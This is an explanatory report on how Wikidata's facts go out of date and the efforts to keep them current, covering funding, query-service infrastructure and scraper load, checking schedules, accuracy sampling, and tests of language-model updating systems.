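Bots, programs that edit under their own accounts, made over 90% of Wikidata's edits in its early years and more than half later. They can import a country's new population figures in an afternoon. But the data they import is only as current as its source, and Farda Sarbas (2024) found that bots often import from Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia article is out of date, the bot copies the outdated fact into Wikidata with almost no work, and a person then has to find it.

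### Who funds Wikidata?

Donors pay for most of Wikidata's software and servers, mainly through two non-profit organisations. Wikimedia Deutschland, which develops most of the software, spent €26.6 million in 2025, including €12.8 million on staff. Its accounts have no separate line for Wikidata. The closest heading, "strong infrastructure of free knowledge", came to €5.75 million, including its fundraising subsidiary. If all of that had gone to Wikidata, which is unlikely, it would have been about five cents per item.

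Wikimedia Deutschland and its subsidiary passed €10.7 million in donations to the Wikimedia Foundation in the United States and received €6.2 million from it for projects. Adding the two organisations' budgets together would therefore count some donations twice.

The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers for Wikipedia, Wikidata and their sister projects. An opinion article in The Signpost (2026) puts the Foundation's total spending at $208 million, including $114 million for salaries. A Foundation tax filing, apparently for the 2024–25 financial year, lists $85.8 million for technology across all its projects. A BigDATAwire article says about 20 to 30 of its paid employees run the computing infrastructure.

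These budgets pay for very little fact-checking, because staff leave the content to volunteers. Doubling either budget would give Wikidata better software and faster servers, and might help volunteers work faster, but it would not directly update entries such as who holds an office. Of the two delays described earlier, this money mostly shortens the second, from the graph to the copy. The first, before a change reaches the graph, depends on unpaid volunteers.

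### What happened when Google stopped paying for Freebase

A graph that belongs to a company has a different weakness, because the company can close it. Google announced in December 2014 that it would wind down Freebase. It stopped accepting public contributions after March 2015 and closed the service in 2016. Paulheim estimated that Freebase's contents had taken $6.75 billion of work to create, but Google's decision depended on what Freebase would cost and bring in from then on. Google also already had a private Knowledge Graph based partly on the same data.

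Google offered Freebase's data to Wikidata for free, but the data had to be checked because Wikidata's editors wanted sources for statements and many of Freebase's had none. Google's engineers built a tool that let Wikidata's editors approve or reject Freebase statements one at a time. At one minute each, checking three billion statements would take 50 million hours, and a large part of Freebase never moved to Wikidata.

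The old Freebase data could still be downloaded, but nobody updated it, which is why the test questions based on it are now so outdated. A developer who builds on a company's graph should find out whether outsiders could run it if the company stopped maintaining it. Outsiders can copy Wikidata's data and software, but they would also have to recruit its volunteers.

### The query service and its abandoned database

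Wikidata has had a similar problem with its database software. Its public query service, which answers live SPARQL queries, has run on Blazegraph since 2015. Amazon acquired the company behind Blazegraph in 2018, and the developers have not updated the software since.

Blazegraph also can't spread one graph across several machines, so each server needs a full copy. Every edit to Wikidata has to reach every copy while the servers are answering queries from the public. At 20 million edits a month, that is roughly eight edits a second. Lydia Pintscher, who leads work on Wikidata at Wikimedia Deutschland, told BigDATAwire that the difficulty lies in the graph's size combined with how fast it changes. A copy that was never updated would be much cheaper to serve, so part of the spending on servers goes to keeping the data current.

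Scientific articles accounted for much of the growth. Volunteers had imported tens of millions of them, at one point about half of the database. In 2025 the Foundation split the graph into one part for scholarly articles and another for everything else. Under the rules in Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, a query that needs both parts has to fetch data from each and combine the results. Wikimedia kept an unsplit version running for tools that needed more time, then switched it off on 20 January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

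The split reduced the load on the servers, but it doubled the team's maintenance work, according to BigDATAwire. Developers who use both parts also had to rewrite their queries. Scholia, a free service that builds profiles of researchers from Wikidata, was one of the tools affected. An AI system that writes its own queries now has to query the part of the graph that holds the answer, or it may treat an empty result from the wrong part as a coverage gap.

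Wikimedia's engineers saw the split as a temporary measure. Wikidata's *New Database Backend for WDQS* reports about one incident a week serious enough to affect the service's performance targets. In it, the team responsible proposes replacing Blazegraph with QLever, an open-source database. In tests between October 2025 and March 2026, QLever loaded all of Wikidata and matched or beat Blazegraph on every performance target. The team also plans to separate the database from the software around it, so the next replacement will need fewer changes.

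The tests used only a limited set of real queries, some of them rewritten, so the full load of public traffic could still cause unexpected problems. Users will also have to do some of the work of moving. Blazegraph has its own functions for tasks such as fetching an item's name or finding places on a map, and Wikimedia Phabricator lists separate guides for rewriting queries that depend on them. According to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), the Foundation wants nobody to be using the old software by the end of that plan.

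Volunteers and staff had discussed the capacity problem since 2018. An article in The Signpost's *Technology report* (2026) argues that nobody did anything wrong, because "delaying the decision always made sense at the time". The delay still did harm, since Wikidata's growth slowed while the database was near its limit. Some coverage gaps may therefore exist because the servers had no room for data that volunteers were willing to add.

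### When AI traffic overloads the service

Heavy traffic can make a live query return old data. This happened when the query service was overloaded for almost four days between 7 and 11 May 2026. At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which draws on Wikimedia's review. The database was so busy that it rejected updates from the software that copies edits into it, and six servers kept returning data more than 20 hours old.

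A 20-hour delay is short compared with that of a search index built months earlier. But developers choose live queries to avoid old data, and most would not have noticed the delay, because an overloaded server can return outdated answers that look current unless the developer checks when it was last updated.

In its review, Wikimedia blamed "aggressive web scrapers", programs that collect large amounts of data automatically, and did not name a company. In October 2026 the Foundation said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its sites and hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. It said this traffic may have contributed to the outage. Nobody has established how much it contributed, and the figures cover a longer period than those four days.

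Much of the cost was staff time. Engineers set their first limits from a sample of one request in 128, which missed one of the scrapers. They found it only on the last day, when somebody read the logs by hand. Meanwhile, the limits also blocked legitimate users. During an earlier attack in January, an emergency block had rejected a person whose program made two requests an hour.

More servers would help with the load, but someone has to pay for them, and scrapers can expand to use whatever capacity is available. In its 2026–27 plan, the Wikimedia Foundation reports "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" and falling page views. This combination is bad for the foundation because it relies on donations and asks for them on its web pages. Someone who gets a Wikidata fact from a chatbot adds to the load but doesn't see the donation appeal or the button for editing an outdated entry.

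### Paid access through Wikimedia Enterprise

The Foundation can charge heavy users through Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial data service it launched in 2021. In the 2024–25 financial year, the service took in $8.3 million and spent $4.4 million, according to its financial report. Revenue had grown 148% in a year and repaid the original investment, but it was still only 4% of the Foundation's total revenue.

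The surplus of $3.9 million is less than 5% of the $85.8 million technology budget, though the surplus has probably grown since. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) names Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms. The terms are not public, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*, so outsiders can't tell whether the price reflects the load each company creates or the value it gets from the data.

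Part of the argument for charging is fairness, because a few large companies create costs that small donors now cover, and overloaded servers shut out researchers and volunteers. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, said that volunteers "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents". According to Datta, the Foundation plans to move more commercial bots to Enterprise and to halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers.

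Paid access can also be more efficient for both sides. A company that keeps its copy of Wikidata current by scraping has to request all 120 million items repeatedly, though most have not changed. At 20 million edits a month, a feed of changes would carry at most about 700,000 items a day, or 0.6% of the total. The company would get newer data, and Wikimedia's servers would do far less work.

Opponents of charging worry about its effect on a shared resource. The French article *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) compares the pressure on open knowledge projects to enclosure, the historical fencing-off of common land. Volunteers contributed on the understanding that everybody could use the result. If defences against AI companies also keep out students and small developers, a project loses part of its purpose and perhaps some of its volunteers.

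Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, object to treating the deals only as cost recovery. They accept that charging for heavy AI traffic looks like "overdue common sense" as a way to recover costs. But they see a wider problem in a handful of firms turning volunteers' work into proprietary models worth billions, and they call for a settlement that involves more of the people affected. A fee that covers server time doesn't compensate anyone for the 19 minutes spent on a statement.

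Paying the volunteers directly would be hard. At $2.25 each, the 16.5 million corrections in the earlier example would cost more than four times Enterprise's revenue, not including the cost of finding the outdated facts. Paying per edit could also encourage people to make many easy edits, such as refining a footballer's height, instead of doing more necessary work, such as noticing that a small company has a new director.

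Wikidata's licence lets anyone copy and reuse the data for free, including commercially, so the Foundation can charge only for a better service, which it sells through Enterprise. A company that does not want to pay can download a free snapshot, which puts little strain on the query service but starts going out of date as soon as it is made. Charging for a fast, reliable feed could therefore leave well-funded products with current facts and smaller ones with older copies, unless the free query service also works well.

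On balance, the case for charging the heaviest commercial users is strong as long as ordinary live queries remain free. The money could pay for servers that keep up with edits, and the paid feed gives large companies a reason to stop scraping. But charging works only on companies that identify themselves, and in May it took engineers four days to find one scraper. The fees also wouldn't pay for much checking. At $2.25 per check, Enterprise's whole surplus for the year would cover about 1.7 million checks, or one in every 950 statements.

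## Which facts should be checked first when effort is limited?

If a year's budget covers only one statement in 950, someone has to choose which statements to check. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000) showed that checking items more often the more often they change is a poor policy. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked at Stanford on a store of 42 million web pages, whose software had to keep revisiting pages to see if they had changed. Maintainers of a knowledge graph have the same problem with statements.

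### How often is a fact right between checks?

Suppose a fact changes at random, λ times a year on average, with a change equally likely on any day (a Poisson process). A value that was right when checked is still right t years later only if the fact has not changed since, which has probability e^(−λt).

If somebody checks the fact f times a year at regular intervals, each interval lasts 1/f years. The average freshness F, the share of time for which the value is right, is the average of e^(−λt) over one interval:

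F = f × ∫ e^(−λt) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1/f

F = (f/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/f))

How often the value is right depends only on the ratio of the change rate λ to the check rate f. With one check per change on average, the value is right 63% of the time. It is wrong the rest of the time because some changes wait a long time for the next check, while some checks find nothing new. Reaching 80% takes slightly more than two checks per change on average.

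Checking each entry at regular intervals also helps. If reviewers pick entries at random, the gaps between checks vary widely and the 63% drops to 50% for the same amount of work.

### Why the best policy can abandon a fact

If one fact changes once a year and another changes 12 times a year, there may be only enough effort for one check a year between them. Splitting that effort evenly would mean checking each fact once every two years.

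| Policy | Checks a year, slow fact | Checks a year, fast fact | Freshness, slow fact | Freshness, fast fact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| In proportion to change rate | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All to the slow fact | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |

The best of these policies never checks the fast-changing fact. That fact stays correct for about a month on average after a check, so checking it once a year adds about one month of correct answers. Checking the slow-changing fact once a year adds more than seven months.

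Leaving the fast fact unchecked is right only while effort is scarce, because each extra check on the same fact helps less than the one before. In this example, the fast fact becomes worth checking once the budget passes about 2.1 checks a year, when the slow fact is already right 80% of the time.

Cho and Garcia-Molina found the same pattern with five items that change between one and five times a day and a budget of five checks a day. They also worked out the best schedule for a different goal, keeping the average age of errors low. An error's age is the time since the recorded value stopped being right.

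| Changes a day | Checks a day for best freshness | Checks a day for lowest age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.09 |

Freshness is the better goal for a fact such as the name of a team's head coach, since a name that went out of date yesterday is as wrong as one from ten years ago. Age suits a figure that changes gradually, such as a town's population, because an older value is usually further from the truth. Even then, the best schedule splits checks almost evenly among facts.

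They proved that when pages change at different rates, visiting them in proportion to those rates always keeps less of a copy up to date than visiting them all equally often. They also visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999, then used the observed change rates to predict how much of a large copy would be up to date if each page were visited once a month on average. The prediction was 12% for visits in proportion to change rate, 57% for equally frequent visits and 62% for the best schedule.

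On the web, then, splitting checks evenly achieves most of the possible benefit, and no one has to estimate change rates. In a knowledge graph, an even split would waste most of the checks, because a large share of statements, such as birthplaces, never change. Maintainers first have to set these stable facts aside. They can then divide their effort fairly evenly among the rest, leaving out those that change too fast to follow.

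A fact that nobody checks anymore stays in the graph, and users may still ask about it. Developers can have the system fetch the current value from an official source when a user asks, or warn that the stored value is probably out of date.

### Weighting facts by demand

The average above gives both facts equal weight. If people ask about one more often, the share of correct answers is a better goal than the share of correct statements, so each fact's freshness should count in proportion to the number of questions about it.

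In the two-fact example, the slow fact gets the whole check. Moving a small part of that check to the fast fact lowers the slow fact's freshness at a rate of 1 − 2/e, or 0.264, per check moved, and raises the fast fact's freshness at a rate of 1/12, or 0.083. The move is worthwhile if people ask about the fast fact more than about 3.2 times (0.264 ÷ 0.083) as often as the slow one.

At ten times the demand, the best schedule gives the fast-changing fact about 69% of the effort. The stored value is still right only 6% of the time, because the fact changes monthly and is checked only about every 17 months. A live source would help far more than adjusting the schedule.

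Cho and Garcia-Molina left this question open, noting only that an item twice as important deserves more checks, but not necessarily twice as many. *Scalable Application-Aware Data Freshening* proposes refresh schedules based on both update rates and users' overall interest in each copy. For an AI system, developers can estimate that interest from a log of past questions. They may also want to give extra weight to facts where a wrong answer does serious harm, such as whether a medicine is still approved.

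### When changes are not random

Many facts change on a known schedule, and for these it is more useful to know the date of the next change than to estimate λ. A US president's term ends on 20 January every fourth year, so one check the next day keeps the entry correct for nearly the whole term unless the president dies or resigns. If a fact instead changes at random, once every four years on average, the formula shows that the same amount of checking keeps its entry correct only 63% of the time. Shrinivasan and Razniewski note that life expectancy figures come out yearly and company profits quarterly, so their updates hardly depend on anything else about the country or firm.

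A person's change rate can also vary over time. Cristiano Ronaldo started at his clubs up to Juventus in 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2018. He averaged three moves in 16 years, or λ = 0.19 a year, but the gaps were one, six and nine years. Shrinivasan and Razniewski observe that footballers tend to move every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on. A schedule based on one rate for all footballers would check young players too rarely and older ones too often.

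The formula also treats facts as independent, although one event can change many of them. *Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a company takeover, which affects the company's subsidiaries, executives and stock identifiers. Such links can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose ten statements about a company all change when it is taken over, and only then, and that this happens once in ten years on average. Checking all ten every year takes ten checks a year. Checking one every year, and the other nine only if it has changed, takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 checks a year and finds the same changes.

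Researchers disagree about how well the random model fits real updates. Cho and Garcia-Molina found a close fit for web pages that changed every ten days on average, but they pooled many pages, which can hide irregular timing in individual ones. Liang, Zhang and Xiao tested 94,873 entries in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike one at a time in *How to Keep a Knowledge Base Synchronized with Its Encyclopedia Source* (2017), and fewer than 8% fitted the model. However, they counted edits, most of which probably did not follow a change in the world, so their result does not show that the facts themselves change in bursts.

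### Following the news

Liang and colleagues built a system to update CN-DBpedia, a knowledge graph that takes its facts from the encyclopedia Baidu Baike. The system could visit only 1,000 pages a day without risking a block, so it had to select them carefully.

The system starts with names in news headlines, popular searches and online discussions. In a trial with 86 such entries, more than half had changed in the previous month, compared with three out of 86 picked at random. It then follows links from those pages, on the theory that news about one person affects others. For example, when Donald Trump became president, facts about his wife changed too. The 86 entries led to 687 more, and 269 of these (39%) changed within a month.

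A trained model chooses among the linked entries by predicting how often each page changes, using features such as its age, length, number of readers and past edits. Of the 100 entries it ranked highest, 79 had changed. Ranking by past edits alone found 73, so the other features helped only a little.

In real use, 46 of the system's first 50 visits found a newer version of the page. The success rate fell as the system worked down its list, to 58% for the last 500 visits. Overall, 687 of the 1,000 visits found a newer version, but a newer version may contain only a spelling correction, so this is not a count of outdated facts.

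A policy can also have a higher success rate and leave the graph less fresh. The system ranks each page by its predicted change rate multiplied by the time since the last visit. Over a whole graph, that rule would visit pages in proportion to their change rates, the policy that does worse than an even split. In the two-fact example, a yearly check of the fast fact almost always finds a change, while a yearly check of the slow fact finds one 63% of the time. Checking the fast fact would give the better success rate but an average freshness of 0.04, compared with 0.32 for checking the slow fact.

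For Wikidata, the news is probably most useful for refreshing a developer's own copy, since volunteers already follow it.

### Asking people the most useful questions

*Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Hao, Chai and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that combines predictions with human checks. The system compares the graph with recent facts from the news to get examples of current and outdated statements, then uses these to train a model that estimates how likely any other statement is to be outdated. People then answer questions about selected statements, such as whether Kevin Durant still plays for the Warriors.

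The system uses logical rules to apply each answer to related statements. For example, two players with the same current team must be teammates. If the graph lists Stephen Curry and Durant on the same team but a person reports that they are no longer teammates, at least one of their team statements must be outdated. The system then raises its estimate that each statement is outdated and may ask about them next. It favours questions that are likely to reveal an outdated fact and whose answers affect many other facts, and it avoids questions that another answer would settle.

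The researchers tested the system on old releases of DBpedia and Yago, another graph built largely from Wikipedia, and used later releases to judge the results. Ten students answered between 1,000 and 5,000 questions. More than 90% of the facts the system finally labelled outdated were in fact outdated, compared with at most 60% for a simulation of Liang and colleagues' method. That method had flagged every fact about Washington, for instance, because the news mentioned that Barack Obama lived there.

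The 90% figure indicates that the final labels were reliable. The cost depends on how many questions people answered about facts that were still current, which the figure doesn't measure. The later releases are also an imperfect guide to the truth, since they include corrections and may repeat facts nobody had updated.

A later system, DEAN, looks for outdated facts in the structure of the graph by modelling how entities and relations fit together (*Deep Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, 2024). This could help with obscure entries that the news never covers. Somebody would still need an outside source to confirm the change and find the new value.

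### Measuring errors costs less than finding them

Finding the outdated facts in a large graph can take millions of checks, but estimating how many there are takes a few hundred. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, use the standard formula for the margin of error. If p is the share of correct statements and n the number of statements in a random sample, then at 95% confidence:

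margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error is widest when p, the share of statements that are correct, is 50%. With that value and a margin of 0.05, n = 385, so 385 random statements are enough to estimate any graph's accuracy to within five percentage points. The formula doesn't include the graph's size, so at one minute per check, the work takes about six and a half hours whether the graph has a million statements or a billion.

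Such a sample finds few of the errors. If 1% of statements are outdated, the sample will contain about four outdated statements, and the rest of the graph will be as outdated as before. A margin of five points is also too wide to track a 1% share. Measuring that share to within half a point takes roughly 1,500 statements. Reviewers should record whether each wrong value is outdated or was never true, because the accuracy figure combines the two.

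Gao and colleagues reduced checking time further by grouping statements about the same entity. Reviewers spend much of their time identifying who or what a statement is about, such as which Michael Jordan, so a second statement about the same person is quicker to check. The method selects entities at random, favoring those with more statements, and reviewers check a few statements about each. On a graph of 2.7 million film facts, this took 1.4 hours instead of 3.5 and estimated the graph's accuracy at 88%, plus or minus five percentage points.

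Marchesin and Silvello (2025) warn that the formula becomes unreliable when a graph is almost entirely right or wrong. If a graph is 99% accurate, a sample of 30 statements has about a 74% chance of containing no errors. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% with a margin of error of zero, even though 1% of the graph's statements are wrong.

Language models can make sampling more efficient even if their judgements are often wrong. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, found that accuracy estimates taken directly from models could be off by as much as 45%. So they used the models only to group entities that seemed similarly reliable, then had people check a sample from each group. This cut the cost by 11% to 54%. If the models sort badly, people have to check more statements, but the estimate is not biased. However,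 the models judged from memory, so they may group outdated facts with reliable ones if their training data is equally old.

### Reusing earlier labels

Gao and colleagues offer two ways for a maintainer who measures accuracy every few months to reuse earlier labels as a graph grows. The first keeps a sample of fixed size and randomly replaces a few of its statements with new ones. The second keeps the old accuracy estimate, samples only the new batch, and averages the two estimates, weighted by the number of statements each covers. For example, if a million old statements are 90% accurate and 250,000 new ones are 80% accurate, the whole graph is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% accurate.

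Combining estimates reduced the effort of an update by up to 80% compared with starting again, and was 20% to 67% more efficient than replacing part of the sample. However, an unlucky first sample continues to distort every later estimate.

Both methods cover only added statements and assume that old labels stay true. In *Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs*, Marchesin and colleagues argue that maintainers should choose which facts to retest within a fixed budget, but they leave open how to choose them.

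The freshness model suggests rechecking changeable facts first. A statement that was right t years ago is still right with probability e^(−λt). For a birthplace, λ is zero, so the label lasts indefinitely. If a player changes clubs every two years on average, a year-old label for the player's club has a 61% chance of still being right. If 300 of 385 sampled statements are about stable facts and 85 are about changeable ones, reviewers can keep the 300 labels, recheck only the 85, and add a sample of new statements.

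Reviewers can also use the rechecks to test the change rates behind the schedule. If the maintainers expected 5% of company directors to change in a year and reviewers find that 20% did, λ for directors is too low. Marchesin and colleagues recommend learning change rates from such results and edit logs, since a rate that is too low leaves facts outdated and one that is too high leads to unnecessary checks.

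## Can language models keep a knowledge graph up to date?

A language model with web search can check a statement for a few cents or less, compared with $2.25 for a person in the earlier estimate. In tests, such models corrected many errors that Wikidata's volunteers had missed, but they also gave wrong answers about facts that Wikidata already had right. Since most statements in a graph are right, those mistakes could outnumber the corrections.

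### The steps of an update

The handover from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney shows what a complete update involves.

1. Notice that Canada's head of government may have changed.
2. Find evidence, such as a recent government web page.
3. Extract the new value, "Mark Carney", from the text.
4. Match that name to the right Wikidata item, and not to someone else with the same name.
5. Close the old statement by giving Trudeau's term an end time, and move the preferred rank to Carney.
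6. Record the source so that other people can check it.

Errors accumulate across the six steps. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all six work only about 74% of the time.

Most research covers only some of the steps. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Event-Driven Changes in Wikidata Entities* (Vandák and Anjomshoaa, 2024) examines the link between events and edits, which matters for the first step. Its prototype compares old and new versions of an entry and asks a model which event in a separate database caused each change. Between 2019 and 2021, for example, editors recorded Donald Trump as a participant in the Trump–Ukraine scandal, and the model correctly linked this to a whistleblower's complaint about a phone call. To find changes that nobody has recorded, the software would have to start from an event and identify the statements it affects.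 The prototype also struggles with obscure entities, the ones volunteers are most likely to neglect.

### AutoVU-KG, step by step

*AutoVU-KG* (Gader and Algergawy, 2025) describes a system that covers most of the process. It first asks a language model to sort properties into those that can change, such as a person's employer, and those that can't, such as place of birth. In a set of Wikidata facts about people, the model classed 145 of 221 properties as changeable. Excluding the rest cut the number of facts to check by about half.

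For each remaining fact, the system searches the web with a question such as "Who is the current CEO of LISI?" It gives the model up to ten results, each with a title, a summary and, if available, a date. The model names the current holder and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. For LISI, a French manufacturer, the results named several people, some of whom ran only one division. The model chose Emmanuel Viellard, who appeared most consistently as head of the whole group.

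If confidence in an answer is high, the system looks for the name in the graph, allowing for small differences in spelling. If the name is missing, it gets an identifier from Wikidata and creates a new entry. A person reviews answers with lower confidence. Matching was a weak point. The company OL Group had changed its name, and a search for the chief executive of "Ada", a motor company, also returned pages about the American Diabetes Association.

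Gader and Algergawy tested three models on facts from Wikidata: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of Llama trained on output from DeepSeek's R1, and GPT-4o mini. One person judged the answers. The ranges in the table cover all three models.

| Type of leader | Statements | Outdated in Wikidata | Correct answers without search | Correct answers with search | Outdated statements corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
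| Company chief executives | 339 | 46% | 44–48% | 87–93% | 82–90% |
| Central bank governors | 25 | 52% | 52–61% | 96–100% | 100% |
| Heads of international organisations | 325 | 62% | 19–27% | 70–73% | 59–65% |

Web search was the deciding factor, because the models' built-in knowledge was often as old as the graph. All 50 national football rankings in a fourth set were outdated, and the researchers left that set out of these tests because rankings change so quickly.

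The paper's abstract reports a cut in outdated facts of "up to 60%" on one dataset, but the paper does not show how the researchers calculated this. The closest result is for the set of international organisations, and the other two sets did better. But all these results come from small sets of leadership posts, about half of them outdated. The percentages also count only repairs, not any correct statements that the system would have replaced with wrong ones.

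The published figures allow a rough estimate of that damage. Of the 325 statements about heads of international organisations, about 200 were outdated and 125 current. GPT-4o mini corrected about 130 of the outdated ones. Its overall accuracy of 73% implies that it also gave wrong answers for about 16 of the current ones. If the system had applied every answer, the number of wrong statements would have fallen from about 200 to 86, a cut of 57%.

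The confidence ratings would have stopped few of these errors. On this set, GPT-4o mini gave 91% of its wrong answers with high confidence, compared with 27% for Llama 3.1. Llama was slightly less accurate but would have added about 26 errors to the graph, compared with 78 for GPT-4o mini. Gader and Algergawy suggest that GPT-4o mini was overconfident because it used only one or a few sources, while the other models had about ten that sometimes disagreed.

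The system mostly lacks the last two steps of an update. It replaces the old value with the new one, which in Wikidata would erase a true statement about the past. To close the old statement instead, it would also have to find the date when the value changed. The published procedure has no step for recording a source.

### Updating a graph from new text

Another approach is to work out from new text what should change in the graph. *EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 376,000 Wikipedia passages and the matching Wikidata edits from 2019 to 2025. A system has to recognise facts already in the graph, add statements about both existing and new entities, connect new entities to others that the passage doesn't mention, and mark statements that have stopped being true.

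Zaporojets and colleagues compared the designs of nine systems that extract facts from text. All nine could at least partly add statements about existing entities, but none could link a new entity to parts of the graph that the text didn't mention, or retire an outdated statement. Such a system might read about Carney's appointment and add it to the graph, but leave Trudeau's term open. A user may then still see only the old name, as the earlier table of queries showed.

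They then tested two systems on a sample of passages. ReLiK is a small, fast program that picks out entities and relations. EDC+ is an adapted system that uses a language model with extra instructions to look for outdated statements. The scores measure how closely the output resembles the expected edits, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Task, 2025 passages | ReLiK | EDC+ |
|---|---|---|
| Add a statement about existing entities | 14.4 | 22.9 |
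| Add a statement about a new entity | 18.0 | 20.7 |
| Connect a new entity to one not in the text | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Mark a statement as outdated | not possible | 19.5 |

EDC+ spotted outdated statements about as well as it added new ones, so the main obstacle may be that nobody had designed systems for the task. But this result is uncertain, because the sample contained few outdated statements and the score ranged from 0 to 21 depending on the year.

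The low scores partly reflect the test setup. Many extracted facts were correct but were not the ones that Wikidata's editors had entered, and neither system had access to the graph it was meant to update. EDC+ also ran on Mistral 7B, a small model far weaker than current ones. More importantly, the test does not penalise false alarms. Zaporojets and colleagues chose this because a fact missing from Wikidata may still be true, but it means a high score wouldn't show that a system is safe to run unsupervised.

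### Checking a statement against a source

A more cautious use of language models is to look for a source that supports an existing statement. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, give a model one statement and one passage, and tell it to choose between direct proof, some indication, and no support. They count only direct proof as confirmation. The model is supposed to rely on the passage and ignore what it learned in training, so each confirmation comes with text that a person can read.

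In a demonstration on Wikidata, researchers found 53 statements about the Czech president Václav Havel that should have had a reference but did not. For one of them, about a prize he had won, the system searched the web and found two supporting pages in about 15 seconds. The model sometimes broke the method's own rule. In another demonstration, it accepted that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence, even though it wrote in its explanation that the passage did not discuss phosphorescence.

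The main test used 3,438 statements from biomedical research. Half were true, and the researchers made the other half by replacing one item in a true statement with another of the same type.

| Statement | Confirmed by Llama 3 70B | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 764 | 955 |
| False | 107 | 1,612 |

When the model confirmed a statement, it was right 88% of the time, but it confirmed only 44% of the true statements. Most wrong confirmations occurred because the passage supported only part of the statement. Adam and Kliegr conclude that the method needs human oversight.

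In a graph that is mostly correct, a model with the same error rates would help identify statements that don't need review but would be poor at finding errors. In 10,000 statements with 100 errors, it would confirm about 4,400 true statements and six false ones. Reviewers could reasonably skip those, which would save 44% of the work. The other 5,594 would contain 94 errors, or 1.7%, barely more than the 1% in the graph as a whole.

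It is also poorly suited to catching outdated facts. A newspaper article from 2023 would count as direct proof that Trudeau is prime minister, because the prompt doesn't include a check of when the passage was written. To check that a fact is current, the system would need to require a recent source.

### Most alarms are false when few facts have changed

The same arithmetic applies to systems that look for changes. Suppose 1% of statements are outdated, and a checker catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the current ones. AutoVU-KG's best result for chief executives was close to these rates. The R1-based model corrected 90% of the outdated names and, judging by its overall accuracy, got roughly 5.5% of the current ones wrong.

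- Of 10,000 statements, 100 are outdated and the checker flags 90 of them.
- The other 9,900 are current and the checker flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (about 15%) are correct. If the system acted on all of them without review, it would repair 90 statements and damage 495, raising the number of wrong statements in the graph from 100 to 505.

If p is the share of statements that are outdated, c the share of those that the checker catches, and w the share of current statements that it wrongly flags, then:

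share of alarms that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

| Outdated | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 46% | 90% | 5% | 94% |

Catching every outdated fact would barely help. Flagging fewer current facts by mistake would help much more, as would checking only facts that change often, since more of them will be outdated. The last row has the same share of outdated facts as the AutoVU-KG set of chief executives, which is why a system can look reliable in that test and still do harm across a whole graph.

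A second checker could also help. If two checkers have the same error rates and the system raises an alarm only when both agree, 77% of alarms are right. This assumes their mistakes are independent, but two models that read the same wrong web page will probably make the same mistake.

### Cheaper models don't make the alarms more accurate

Even though 85% of its alarms are false, the checker reduces the number of statements reviewers look at for each outdated one they find from 100 to 6.5. But in the earlier example of 1.65 billion statements, one pass through the graph would still produce about 97 million alarms. At the US federal minimum wage, reviewing them would cost about $12 million at one minute each and $217 million at 19 minutes each.

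One minute may be too little, because a reviewer has to open the source, make sure it is about the right person or company, look for a date, and decide whether it supports the new value. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the American non-profit Wiki Education describes similar work by its staff, who spot-checked new Wikipedia editors' citations to make sure the sources existed. Checking that a source exists is not enough, because AI-written text often makes claims that the cited source doesn't support.

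Automatic checking is already fairly cheap. Gader and Algergawy paid about $30 per 1,000 checks with GPT-4o mini, about $5 for the model and the rest for web search. At that rate, checking the whole graph would cost about $50 million. The other two models used a search service that charged $1 per 1,000 queries, not including the cost of running the models.

If the same model became ten times cheaper, its share of the $50 million would fall from about $8 million to $0.8 million, but the search fees and the number of alarms would stay the same, and 85% of the alarms would still be false. A maintainer could spend the savings on a stronger model or a second check, which could lower that percentage.

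### When models cite pages that other models wrote

All these methods assume that the web is a source of evidence independent of language models, which becomes less true as models write more of it. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong name for a company's director, and a business directory publishes the answer. An update system finds the directory and enters the name in Wikidata. Other chatbots then repeat the name and cite Wikidata. This is circular sourcing, and each copy makes the error look better supported.

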